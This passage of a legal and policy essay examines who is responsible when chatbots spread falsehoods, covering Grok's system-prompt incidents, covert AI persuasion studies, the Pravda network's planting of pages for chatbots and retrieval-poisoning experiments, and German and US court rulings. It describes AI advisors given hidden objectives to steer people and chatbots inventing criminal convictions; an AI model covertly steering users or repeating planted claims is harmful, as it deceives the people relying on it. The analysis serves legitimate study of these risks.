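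Legislators could change part of this. Claims Journal reports that in July 2026 Delaware officials unveiled a plan for a legal structure, the AIC, that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. Such a firm could presumably hold money and appear in court, like other corporations. The mayor would sue the firm, not the model, so replacing the model wouldn't cancel the debt. But he could recover only what the firm had, and founders who expected lawsuits would have good reason to leave it with very little, unless the law required minimum capital or insurance.

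An autonomously run firm would also give courts a reason to care about the model's state of mind. Under *Sullivan*, a plaintiff has to prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, and this firm might have no such people. If a court looked only for human knowledge, the firm could keep repeating a falsehood after any number of complaints without ever acting with malice. Looking at the model instead would mean relying on lie detectors and the model's written reasoning, which researchers don't yet trust.

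## Operators who give hidden instructions and outsiders who plant sources

The newspaper's owner wrote the chatbot's instructions because he wanted voters to think badly of the mayor, so anyone who scanned the chatbot for lies would be examining the wrong party. The reader asked an honest question about the town hall, the developer may never have heard of the mayor, and the model wrote roughly what its instructions called for. When a chatbot repeats a fake court report, the person who wanted the falsehood told takes no part in the conversation. In both cases, an investigator who considered only the user, the developer and the model would clear all three and wrongly conclude that nobody meant to deceive.

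### How a system prompt steers an answer

The system prompt comes before every user's question, so an instruction to disparage the mayor makes unflattering sentences more probable in every answer, even one about rubbish collection. Developers also train models to follow operators' instructions, within the limits of their usage policies. People who read the owner's editorials can discount the opinions in them because they know whose they are, but nothing in the chat box shows that the chatbot's answers reflect the owner's opinions.

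A system prompt can mislead people without containing a false statement. Fortune (2025) reports that in February 2025, users of Grok noticed a new line in its instructions, "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". If someone then asked who spreads misinformation on X, every name in the answer might be defensible, but the answer would still mislead by leaving others out. Users caught this instruction because xAI let them read Grok's system prompts, which most operators don't allow.

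### Grok and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, Grok spent several hours telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The Star (2025) reports that an employee made the change. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI also said the change had bypassed its review process. The company promised stricter checks, public system prompts and round-the-clock monitoring, but didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

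SpaceDaily quotes Grok's explanation that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI" to raise the subject. A chatbot's account of its makers' motives is poor evidence, but the model processes the system prompt as part of its text, so it can sometimes report what the prompt contains. xAI's statement confirmed that someone at the company had given an instruction, but left open whether "my creators" meant the company or one person in it.

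xAI couldn't blame a rogue employee for what happened in July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes new official instructions that told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Another line told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated. Grok was soon calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the directive, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Read literally, that line asked for evidence and not for falsehoods. xAI seems to have wanted a certain tone and got a good deal more, much as the newspaper owner asked for disparagement and got an invented conviction.

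### Whether one employee's intent is the company's

xAI's explanation of the May incident shows that somebody meant Grok to give a particular response. It doesn't show that this person thought the response was false. An employee who sincerely believed in a white genocide would be in the same position as the user who believes the rumour about the mayor, though with a vastly larger audience.

Courts use several rules to decide whether to attribute an employee's state of mind to the company, and these rules give different results here. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), American federal courts have generally treated an employee's crime as the company's if the employee was acting within the job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company. An act can fall within the job even if it breaks an internal rule. Neither Grok incident led to a criminal charge,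 but under this test the February change looks like xAI's own act. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said the employee had made a change "that they thought would help" without asking for confirmation. English criminal law traditionally looked for the company's "directing mind", usually somebody near the top, so it would not have attributed an engineer's intent to the company.

The "brought home" rule in American libel law normally protects developers, because nobody at the company chose the sentence about the mayor. But someone who writes an instruction to produce a particular claim is about as responsible for its publication as a newspaper editor would be.

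The company's response on discovering the instruction may be a better guide to sorting falsehoods than any of these rules. xAI reversed both unauthorised changes quickly, which suggests that it didn't share the intent behind them (or didn't want to be seen to share it). If it had left the May instruction in place for a month, it would have been hard to defend the distinction between the employee's intent and the company's. Two such incidents in three months are also evidence that xAI was careless about who could edit the prompt, which is a different fault from deceit.

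### What covert steering does to people

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that open argument worked better than hidden persuasion. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

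Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues note that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, so experiments that assign people to such conversations probably overstate the political danger.

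This is good news about operators who push opinions, but the experiment tested persuasion on economic policy, where people can argue honestly for either side. It did not test falsehoods such as an invented criminal conviction. A chatbot can state one in a single sentence, and a reader who knows little about the mayor has no settled view to defend.

Other experiments come closer to the newspaper's chat box. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave AI advisors the hidden objective of steering people towards a worse option. The 233 participants faced ordinary decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy, and in some scenarios one of the bad options was a product that didn't exist. Advisors with the hidden objective raised the odds of preferring a worse option five- to eightfold. In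 the financial scenarios, 86.8% of participants still called one kind of misaligned advisor helpful, and 78.9% said the same of the other. These participants wanted advice on the subject the advisor was steering, whereas in the eight-week experiment the chatbot could steer people only when the subject came up, which may explain much of the difference. The newspaper's readers are probably in between, because they ask about local affairs but not usually about the mayor's character.

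Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, did test falsehood. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model they had told to argue for or against it. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Instructing them to give only accurate information sharply reduced their ability to promote the theory, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote it. A later correction could undo the damage, but this helps only if someone knows the reader needs one.

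A persuader's intent seems to matter little to the result. In *Just the Facts* (2026), chatbots that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories did about as well when the researchers removed the instruction to persuade and left only relevant facts and counterarguments. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them also made no detectable difference. Forbidding the AI to use evidence and reasoned argument did weaken the effect. If false evidence works the same way, people who read about an invented conviction will be about equally misled whether or not anyone meant to persuade them.

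An operator may also get falsehoods by asking only for persuasion. The London School of Economics describes research that checked nearly half a million claims made by chatbots in political conversations. Arguments full of facts and evidence changed the most minds, but the more information the chatbots included, the less accurate it tended to be. The newspaper owner could therefore ask for a convincing case against the mayor, sincerely expect a true one, and still get invented crimes.

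People may be poor witnesses to how they were steered. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 data analysts an AI agent that favoured one of two defensible choices, picked by a coin toss, and made the best honest case for it. The analysts made the choice the agent favoured in 86% of the analytical decisions. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A court investigating how the newspaper's chat box influenced voters would learn more from the system prompt than from the voters' testimony.

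### How planted pages reach a chatbot

An outsider can't edit the system prompt, but can publish pages that a model processes in training or through retrieval, when the chatbot searches the web during a conversation. In training, a planted page's influence is diluted by everything else the developer has collected, and the page can't affect a model until the developer trains a new one, but its claim may then persist after the page is gone. Through retrieval, the page can affect answers on the day it appears, but only for as long as the search returns it.

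An early experiment showed how few pages outsiders need to plant. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a question-answering system that searched 21 million passages and got 41.2% of 1,500 questions right. The researchers then added about 3,000 passages, roughly 0.01% of the collection, that restated a chosen wrong answer to each question in ten different ways. The system's score fell to 14.6%. When they instead added background documents that a model had generated without being told to mislead, some containing hallucinations, the score fell only to 39.3%. The search method and the models are now old, but unlike later audits, the experiment compared the same system with and without the planted text.

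The wording of a planted page can be evidence of an outsider's intent. A page that says the same thing in ten different ways would seem bizarre to a human reader, so its author was probably writing for machines.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant sources is a network of about 150 websites called Pravda, separate from those using the Pravda.ru domain, which republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, accuse the network of writing for chatbots. The full report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024, but the network's main English-language site had only about 955 visitors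 a month. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a rate of 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard journal.

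| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in an innocent, a leading and a malign version | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda pages | 56 (12%), all to stories with false claims | 34 (8%), of which 4 used the link to support a false claim |

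The prompts probably account for a good part of the gap. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which presupposes that he did, and six of ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had. A third of NewsGuard's prompts came from a "malign actor" who wanted misinformation, and complying with such a request is a different failure from misinforming an honest user. Some false answers did come from neutral questions. Four of the ten chatbots confirmed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump when NewsGuard simply asked whether it had happened. But the 33.55% works out at 151 false answers, and there were 150 malign prompts, so the headline figure would be about the same if every malign prompt had produced a false answer and almost no other prompt had. It therefore reveals little about what honest users get.

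Timing may also have helped the chatbots in the Harvard study. The researchers took five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard's report and collected the answers on 22 April 2025, about six weeks after it was published. By then the chatbots could find articles debunking those claims. When UTS (2025) repeated two of NewsGuard's prompts that November, ChatGPT and Copilot called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers. The products in the Harvard study also differed more than its average shows, since Gemini gave about two thirds of the 21 false answers. Developers have replaced all these models, so neither percentage describes what a voter would see in late 2026. The 2026 newspaper test of voter guides did show that chatbots still pick up errors from unreliable websites, even without anyone planting them.

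Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 links to Pravda appeared in answers to narrow questions, either NewsGuard's or ones the researchers had modelled on Pravda stories, such as one about 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. Their broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced none. They also argue that a network trying to exploit such gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates everything in bulk.

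Gaps and planting can occur together, however. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could create a gap artificially, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) mentions earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting such gaps. A small-town mayor's court record is almost a perfect data void, where a few fake court reports might have no competition. The Harvard explanation is therefore rather alarming when applied to local politics, even if it is reassuring about famous wars.

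Planted pages can also reach a chatbot indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited the network's pages. Those contributors may well have been honest, but Wikipedia is a popular source of training text.

Neither audit tested whether the network caused the false answers, which would require comparing chatbots that could see its pages with chatbots that couldn't. Even that test wouldn't show what the network's owners intended. They could be trying hard to deceive people through chatbots and mostly failing, or aiming at human readers and reaching chatbots by accident. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes a similar distinction between false stories that seep into search results and deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

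### Acting through an innocent agent

Under the criminal law doctrine of innocent agency, a person who, with a guilty state of mind, causes someone unknowing to act is treated as having done the act. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and called it medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court treated the mother as the murderer. The Model Penal Code has a version of the doctrine.

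The outsider who plants fake court reports fits the rule well. He knows the reports are false, wants voters to believe them and relies on a chatbot to pass them on. He may not know which chatbot will find them or who will ask, but the mother hadn't planned on the five-year-old either. Even if he wrote the reports for human readers and a chatbot picked them up by accident, the voter's false belief is still the result he wanted. The author of an April Fool's joke doesn't want anyone to go on believing it, so if a chatbot repeats the joke as news, there is no guilty intent to trace back to the author.

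A chatbot isn't a person, but holding someone responsible for harm they do with a thing, such as a trap, requires no special doctrine. The doctrine exists because human intermediaries make their own choices, which could otherwise break the link between the planner and the harm. A chatbot resembles a human intermediary in that its answers vary. If it rejects the fake report nine times out of ten and repeats it once, the outsider is hardly less responsible for that repetition.

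The model's reasoning may mark the court report as a probable fake while its answer repeats the report anyway. A human intermediary who did that would no longer be innocent, and the law would usually treat them as the main offender and the outsider as an accomplice. But no court can convict a chatbot, so applying this rule strictly would make the outsider an accomplice to a crime that nobody committed. It seems better to treat the chatbot as innocent whatever its reasoning contains.

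Innocent agency fits the newspaper owner less well, because it attributes the chatbot's act to him but can't supply a state of mind he lacks. He wanted to hurt the mayor and may never have thought about a conviction. The British offence of sending false messages requires knowledge that the information is false, so he would not be guilty of it. Actual malice requires only serious doubt about whether the accusations were true, and a court could find that he had such doubt if he had watched the chatbot invent scandals during a trial run and left the instruction in place.

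How closely the answer matches the instruction also matters. Accusing the mayor of bribery is an obvious way to disparage the mayor. If the chatbot had accused the mayor's rival instead, it would be odd to attribute that falsehood to the owner, who would have been horrified by it.

### When nobody has the whole intent

The chatbot could spread a falsehood even without a scheming owner. For example, an editor tells it to be tough on local politicians because readers enjoy it. A designer who is tired of vague answers tells it to always give specific details, and a technician turns off web search to save money. The chatbot then falsely tells a reader that the mayor was convicted of bribery in 2019. Each decision is defensible, but together they make such an invention much more likely. Innocent agency doesn't apply here, because no guilty person is acting through the editor, the designer or the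 technician.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this kind of problem its usual name, the responsibility gap. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. The manufacturer or user of an ordinary machine meets those conditions. A machine that learns can change its own rules of behaviour, so sometimes nobody can predict or control what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would then be unjust to blame anyone, and that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

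One reply is that people can control whether they use an unpredictable machine. Anyone who has used chatbots could have predicted this sort of sentence, even if nobody at the newspaper could have predicted the exact words. Similarly, a person who keeps a dangerous animal can't predict whom it will bite. The reply is convincing about responsibility for the harm, but it doesn't show that anybody meant to deceive, because the fault in question is taking a risk.

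In 2021, Daniel Tigard denied that technology creates such a gap, because holding somebody responsible can involve more than blame. We can demand an explanation from the editor, expect a correction and insist on better instructions without believing that the editor lied. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued the same year that there are four gaps, concerning blame, moral accountability, public accountability and the duty to prevent harm. On that view, the newspaper could close the last three by explaining the error, keeping records and testing the chat box, but the gap in blame for deceiving the voter would remain.

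That last gap may not need closing. If nobody intended to deceive, it is accurate to blame nobody for the deception. Wanting to close the gap also carries a danger, which John Danaher described in 2016 as a "retribution gap". When a machine does harm, people look for somebody who deserves punishment, and they may pick someone who doesn't. A company under pressure has an incentive to blame a junior employee. xAI's explanations may have been true, but a claim that one employee acted alone deserves checking against the record of who edited and approved the prompt.

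### Adding up what employees knew

The newspaper's position gets worse if the mayor writes in. A clerk reads the letter, checks the court's register and learns that there was no conviction. The clerk then files the letter, unaware that the chat box is still showing the accusation. The technician sees in the logs that the accusation appears every day, but hasn't seen the letter. Between them the employees have all the facts, but none of them knows that the newspaper is spreading a falsehood.

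American courts have sometimes combined such facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who split them among several cheques. The trial judge told the jury that if different employees each knew part of what the law required, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court upheld this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into compartments and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

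English judges refused to find fraud by combining one person's knowledge with another's statement in *Armstrong v Strain*, a case from the early 1950s. The owner of a bungalow knew it suffered from subsidence, and his agent, who didn't know, gave a buyer a misleadingly good account of it. Patrick Devlin, the trial judge, held that two innocent states of mind don't add up to a dishonest one, and the Court of Appeal agreed that the owner wasn't liable for fraud. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), a securities fraud case, an American appeals court similarly looked at the state of mind of the officials who made or approved the statement, and declined to pool what all the employees knew.

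These decisions conflict less than they seem to, because different people's knowledge can be combined in a way that dishonest aims can't. If the newspaper has the letter and the logs, it can reasonably be said to have the information. But neither employee wanted a voter to believe anything false, and combining the letter and the logs doesn't create such a wish. Pooled knowledge might therefore make the newspaper liable under a law that required only knowledge, but it wouldn't make the sentence disinformation under the everyday definition.

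Even the American approach pools knowledge only within a single company. The developer's own tests might show that its model often invents crimes when an operator demands specific details and turns off search. The newspaper knows that it has done both. Either company could prevent the false accusation if it knew what the other knew, but the bank's case gives a court no way to combine their knowledge.

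## Courts that hold companies liable without asking about intent

American courts have no way to combine what a newspaper knows with what a developer knows, so both may lack the knowledge that libel law requires, even if either could have prevented the falsehood. This problem does not arise when the law lets a court act against a false statement regardless of what anyone knew. Since 2025, several courts, most of them German, have applied such laws to chatbots and AI search.

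These courts decide whose statement a chatbot's text is, not whether that party meant it. A newspaper that confuses the mayor with a namesake makes a false statement about the mayor without meaning to. An outsider who plants fake court reports does mean voters to believe them, but when a search company's chatbot repeats them, the sentence a voter reads may still count as the company's statement. A ruling that attributes a falsehood to Google therefore makes Google liable for it, but doesn't show that Google meant to deceive anyone.

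### The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

In January 2026, somebody searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing company together with *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam", a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview above the results began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices and for luring customers into subscription traps. It also linked the company to unrelated businesses. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the company.

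The company and an affiliate complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May a regional court, LG München I (2026), prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

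The court relied on a section of the German Civil Code that originally protected property. If a neighbour's wall leans over the boundary, the landowner can demand that the neighbour stop the interference, however careful the builder was. German courts have long applied the same rule to reputation. Fault doesn't matter, because a court order under this rule only stops the interference and doesn't punish anyone.

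The rule is less strict for those who contribute only indirectly. An ordinary search engine, which helps people find other people's pages, has to act only after a specific complaint alerts it to an obvious violation. Google argued that it was in this position, but the judges disagreed, mainly because the overview contained claims that none of the linked pages made. No source connected the company to the other businesses or accused it of frequently changing its name. The overview also had its own wording and structure, from the opening "Yes" to a list of recommendations for customers. The court attributed the results to Google, whether or not anyone there had read them, because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

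Google replied that users know they shouldn't trust AI text blindly and can follow the links to check it. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a headline that makes complete sense by itself can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it, since many people read only the headline. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link. In *Walters*, by contrast, OpenAI's warnings helped it win, though the warnings Riehl received were far more specific.

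The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had earlier spared search engines from checking every page they list, because people couldn't make sense of the internet without search engines. LG München I thought this reason didn't extend to AI Overviews, since the ordinary links already help people make sense of the internet. It also worried about leaving victims without a remedy. Victims couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages over the false claims, because those owners never made them. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, it could ignore any that took some investigation to detect. These might include an invented criminal conviction, which looks ordinary until somebody checks the court's register.

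The court decided what the overview meant by asking how an unprejudiced and sensible audience would understand it. Neither the speaker's intention nor the victim's personal reading was relevant. Lord Shaw took much the same view of the Sunday Chronicle's article in 1909.

The absence of a mind did count against Google on one point. Some of the accusations were opinions, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact. The court gave these opinions less weight because they came from an algorithm and didn't express any person's conviction. One might object that the court treated the text as Google's for liability but not fully as Google's for free speech. The two positions are compatible if the law protects opinions for the sake of the people who hold them, but harder to reconcile if it also protects them for the sake of readers, who can find an opinion useful whatever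 produced it.

The court didn't require fault, but it still rejected some of the companies' requests. Google had to prove that claims damaging the companies' reputation were true, and complaints by unknown customers on review sites weren't enough. But the court refused to ban a claim that the companies worked with a certain debt collector, because it wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the companies hadn't shown it was false. The court also refused to ban an accusation that didn't appear in the overviews and was at most a conclusion readers might draw.

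The judgment leaves some doubt about whether a company is liable if it has received no complaint. The judges said one might consider requiring Google to check a statement only after somebody had pointed out a possible problem. They didn't have to decide, because Google had received two complaints and still hadn't compared the overview with its sources. A search company that invents the mayor's conviction and first hears about it in a lawsuit could still argue that it had no duty to check before then.

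In June, Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Bavaria's legal database still listed no appeal at the end of August. Even if Google appeals, the case is unlikely to settle the law for the whole country, because German interim injunction proceedings can't go beyond the higher regional courts to the Federal Court of Justice.

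### Berlin and Aachen

Four days after the Munich judgment, another regional court treated Google's AI answers differently. The case before LG Berlin II (2026) concerned "scent twins", cheap perfumes that imitate famous ones. When users asked for twins of a particular brand, Google's AI listed sellers and linked to their websites, and the brand's owner objected to this use of its trade marks. The court ruled for Google because it regarded the answers as a "new search result format" (quoted in The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*) rather than Google's own commercial communication.

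The law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the two rulings don't necessarily conflict. The Berlin judges applied trade mark law, where the test is whether a company used a brand to promote its own goods or services, and Google doesn't sell perfume. The AI's text also largely matched the ordinary search results, and each statement had a supporting link. In the Munich case, the AI had added accusations that appeared nowhere else.

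If this is right, Google is more clearly responsible for a conviction its model invents than for one it repeats from a planted court report that it links to. But the difference may be small. LG München I also held Google responsible for accusations that might have come from customer reviews, because the AI had reformulated them. By that reasoning, the overview about the mayor would be Google's statement even though only the outsider intended to deceive.

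A later case closely resembles the mayor's. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes a doctor and former professor at a university hospital whose colleague searched for his name in August 2026 together with the German word for suspension from duties. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers than AI Overviews, attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits that belonged to a different former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day to explain the mix-up, but Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter in September didn't help either, and searches with other terms produced similar texts. The regional court in Aachen then issued an interim injunction prohibiting the false answers.

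The judges in Aachen could stop the falsehood without finding out who at Google had decided not to act or why. An American court would have asked whether the doctor was a public figure and which Google employee had read his letter.

### Grok's account and a clinic's chatbot

In August 2025, the X account of xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding, including the campaign group Campact. Campact denied receiving any such money. xAI had the opportunity to respond but offered no evidence, so LG Hamburg (2025) treated the claim as false and prohibited it the following month. Only three short paragraphs of the order address the fact that an AI wrote the post. The court didn't think users would discount the post because of this, since Grok described its answers as based on facts. It also held that xAI had made the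 statement its own by presenting it on its account.

The order is brief and the company didn't defend the claim, so other courts may not give it much weight. It also relies on a public account, which makes attribution easy. Holding a company liable for a reply in a private chat would need a different argument, perhaps the Munich court's point about control over the system.

The higher regional court in Hamm heard a case about a company that runs a chatbot but didn't build it. The company, a cosmetic clinic called Aesthetify, had the chatbot on its website for questions and appointments. In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot whether the clinic's two managing directors, who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said they were. When asked two more questions, it gave the directors two other specialist titles, neither of which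 exists in Germany. Both were doctors, but neither had completed any specialist training.

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the clinic under unfair competition law, which prohibits businesses from misleading customers about their qualifications. According to the association's published copy of the May 2026 judgment, the clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision lay behind its answers. The clinic also said that a contractor had built the chatbot using only the website's texts, which contained no false titles.

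The court accepted that nobody had decided on the individual answers, but thought this didn't matter. It drew on an earlier case about a website that assembled contracts automatically from customers' responses. Nobody had approved each contract, but the contracts counted as the company's conduct because it had chosen to offer the software. The clinic had likewise chosen to put a chatbot on its website and could influence what the chatbot generated. The judges found proof of that influence in two changes the clinic made after the complaint. It added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question mentioned specialists, and a filter that suppressed the word.

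The clinic also lost on a second ground. Even if it had been liable only for failing to take precautions, it should have expected patients to ask about qualifications and known that a chatbot might invent the answer. The judges also rejected its argument that everyone distrusts chatbots, because they doubted that a clinic that believed this would have used one to talk to customers.

The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, expects the Federal Court to revisit the question and sees the rulings from Hamburg, Hamm and Munich, along with one from Frankfurt, as converging on liability. The Berlin ruling fits that pattern less well. An appeal about misleading advertising also might not settle how German law treats a false accusation against a mayor.

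### An airline's chatbot, and who had to answer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is often cited alongside these cases, but it did involve fault. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

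Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives, including its chatbot, told customers. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from the chatbot. That established only that the chatbot's answer counted as Air Canada's statement. Moffatt won because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and he had reasonably relied on its answer. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

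The following table shows the company that each court held responsible.

| Case | False statement | Company held responsible | Its role | Did the claim require fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, 2025 | A campaign group receives state money | xAI | Developer and operator | No |
| Munich, 2026 | A publishing company runs scams | Google | Developer and operator | No |
| Aachen, 2026 | A doctor has a criminal conviction | Google | Developer and operator | No |
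| Hamm, 2026 | A clinic's directors are specialists | Aesthetify | Operator | No |
| *Moffatt*, 2024 | A passenger can claim a discount after travelling | Air Canada | Operator | Yes, negligence |

In the two cases where the operator was an ordinary business, the claimant sued the operator, so neither court had to decide what the company behind the model might owe. Suing the operator makes sense when a chatbot speaks for a business about its own services. Under the approach in Hamm and Munich, the chat box's sentence about the mayor would probably count as the newspaper's statement too. The mayor could then get an injunction without proving that the owner wrote the line in the system prompt or knew the mayor was innocent.

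It is less clear whether the company is also liable for falsehoods that a user provokes. The judges in Hamm didn't decide this, because the questions about Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick weren't loaded. A Munich copyright judgment suggests one answer (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). It held a language model's operators responsible for infringing output because they controlled the process, but accepted that this control can pass to a user who provokes the output with more than simple prompts. If courts extended the idea to false statements, the liar would be responsible for the article he orders, but the company would still be responsible for a conviction that the model invents for an honest user. The believer would probably be responsible too, despite being sincere, because he also orders an article.

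### Section 230 and the word "another"

In the United States, a company might be able to argue that a chatbot's sentence isn't legally the company's statement. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". *Does Section 230 Protect AI?* (Brown, 2026) gives the standard example, in which the person who wrote a defamatory Facebook post is responsible for it and Meta isn't.

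Section 230 also depends on whose statement it is, not on what anyone knew, but in this case that protects the company. In a 1997 case that Fortune (2025) mentions, the internet provider AOL escaped liability for defamatory posts even though the victim had complained about them. If a Facebook user posts that the mayor was convicted, Section 230 shields Meta from a libel suit even if Meta's staff learn that the post is false.

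The protection covers only other people's information. A company loses that protection if it is responsible, even "in part", for the "creation or development" of the content, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). When a model invents the mayor's conviction, it is hard to say who other than the company provided that information. The user asked what the mayor was known for, and no page in the training text mentioned a conviction.

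The lawyer Jess Miers, then at the trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that Section 230 should apply because a chatbot's output depends entirely on the user's instructions. GZERO Media reports that Miers also expected this to be hard to prove in court. The argument is fairly strong when a user pastes in a false story and asks for a rewrite, because the user supplied the accusation, but it is weak for the honest question about the mayor, which contained no accusation. Reason quotes Eric Goldman's suggestion that the law might eventually treat models and users as "some kind of co-creators", but Section 230 has no obvious category for them.

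A company might instead argue that its model only remixes other people's text. The Daily Journal argues that this defense should fail if the false claim didn't exist before the chatbot generated it. It also cites Volokh's point that people, too, speak by rearranging words they have encountered, and that this doesn't excuse them when the result is libelous. The defense is stronger when a chatbot quotes a planted court report, because someone else did provide that information. Section 230 might therefore protect a company whose chatbot repeats an outsider's lie, but not one whose model generates the same falsehood by accident.

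No court seems to have decided the question for a chatbot's text. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026) described it as an issue that courts had yet to face. The closest decisions concern other uses of AI. In 2024, a federal court in California held that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. In *Forrest* (2024) and *Bouck* (2026), two cases about advertising tools on Meta's platforms, judges treated it as a question of fact whether Meta had contributed enough to the advertisements to lose its protection. Katten points out that the court in *Bouck* only refused to dismiss the case at an early stage, and that its decision doesn't bind other courts. *Walters* and *Starbuck* both went ahead under ordinary libel law.

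The federal appeals court for the western states held in August 2026 that Section 230 protects companies from liability but not from being sued. Even a successful defence might now come later and cost more. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230*, criticises the ruling, arguing that the law's main benefit was to end weak cases quickly.

A company's First Amendment and Section 230 defences are also in some tension. To claim the First Amendment for itself, it would say that the chatbot's sentence is its own speech, but to use Section 230 it would say that the sentence is somebody else's. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court treated the recommendations of TikTok's algorithm as TikTok's own expression and therefore held that Section 230 didn't cover them. A company can argue both positions in the alternative, but a judge who accepts the First Amendment argument has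 a reason to reject the Section 230 one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* adds that if AI output isn't speech at all, neither defence works.

### Accuracy under data protection law

People in the European Union and Norway can also challenge a falsehood about themselves under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. The GDPR protects only human beings, so it would cover a mayor but didn't help the publishing company in Munich.

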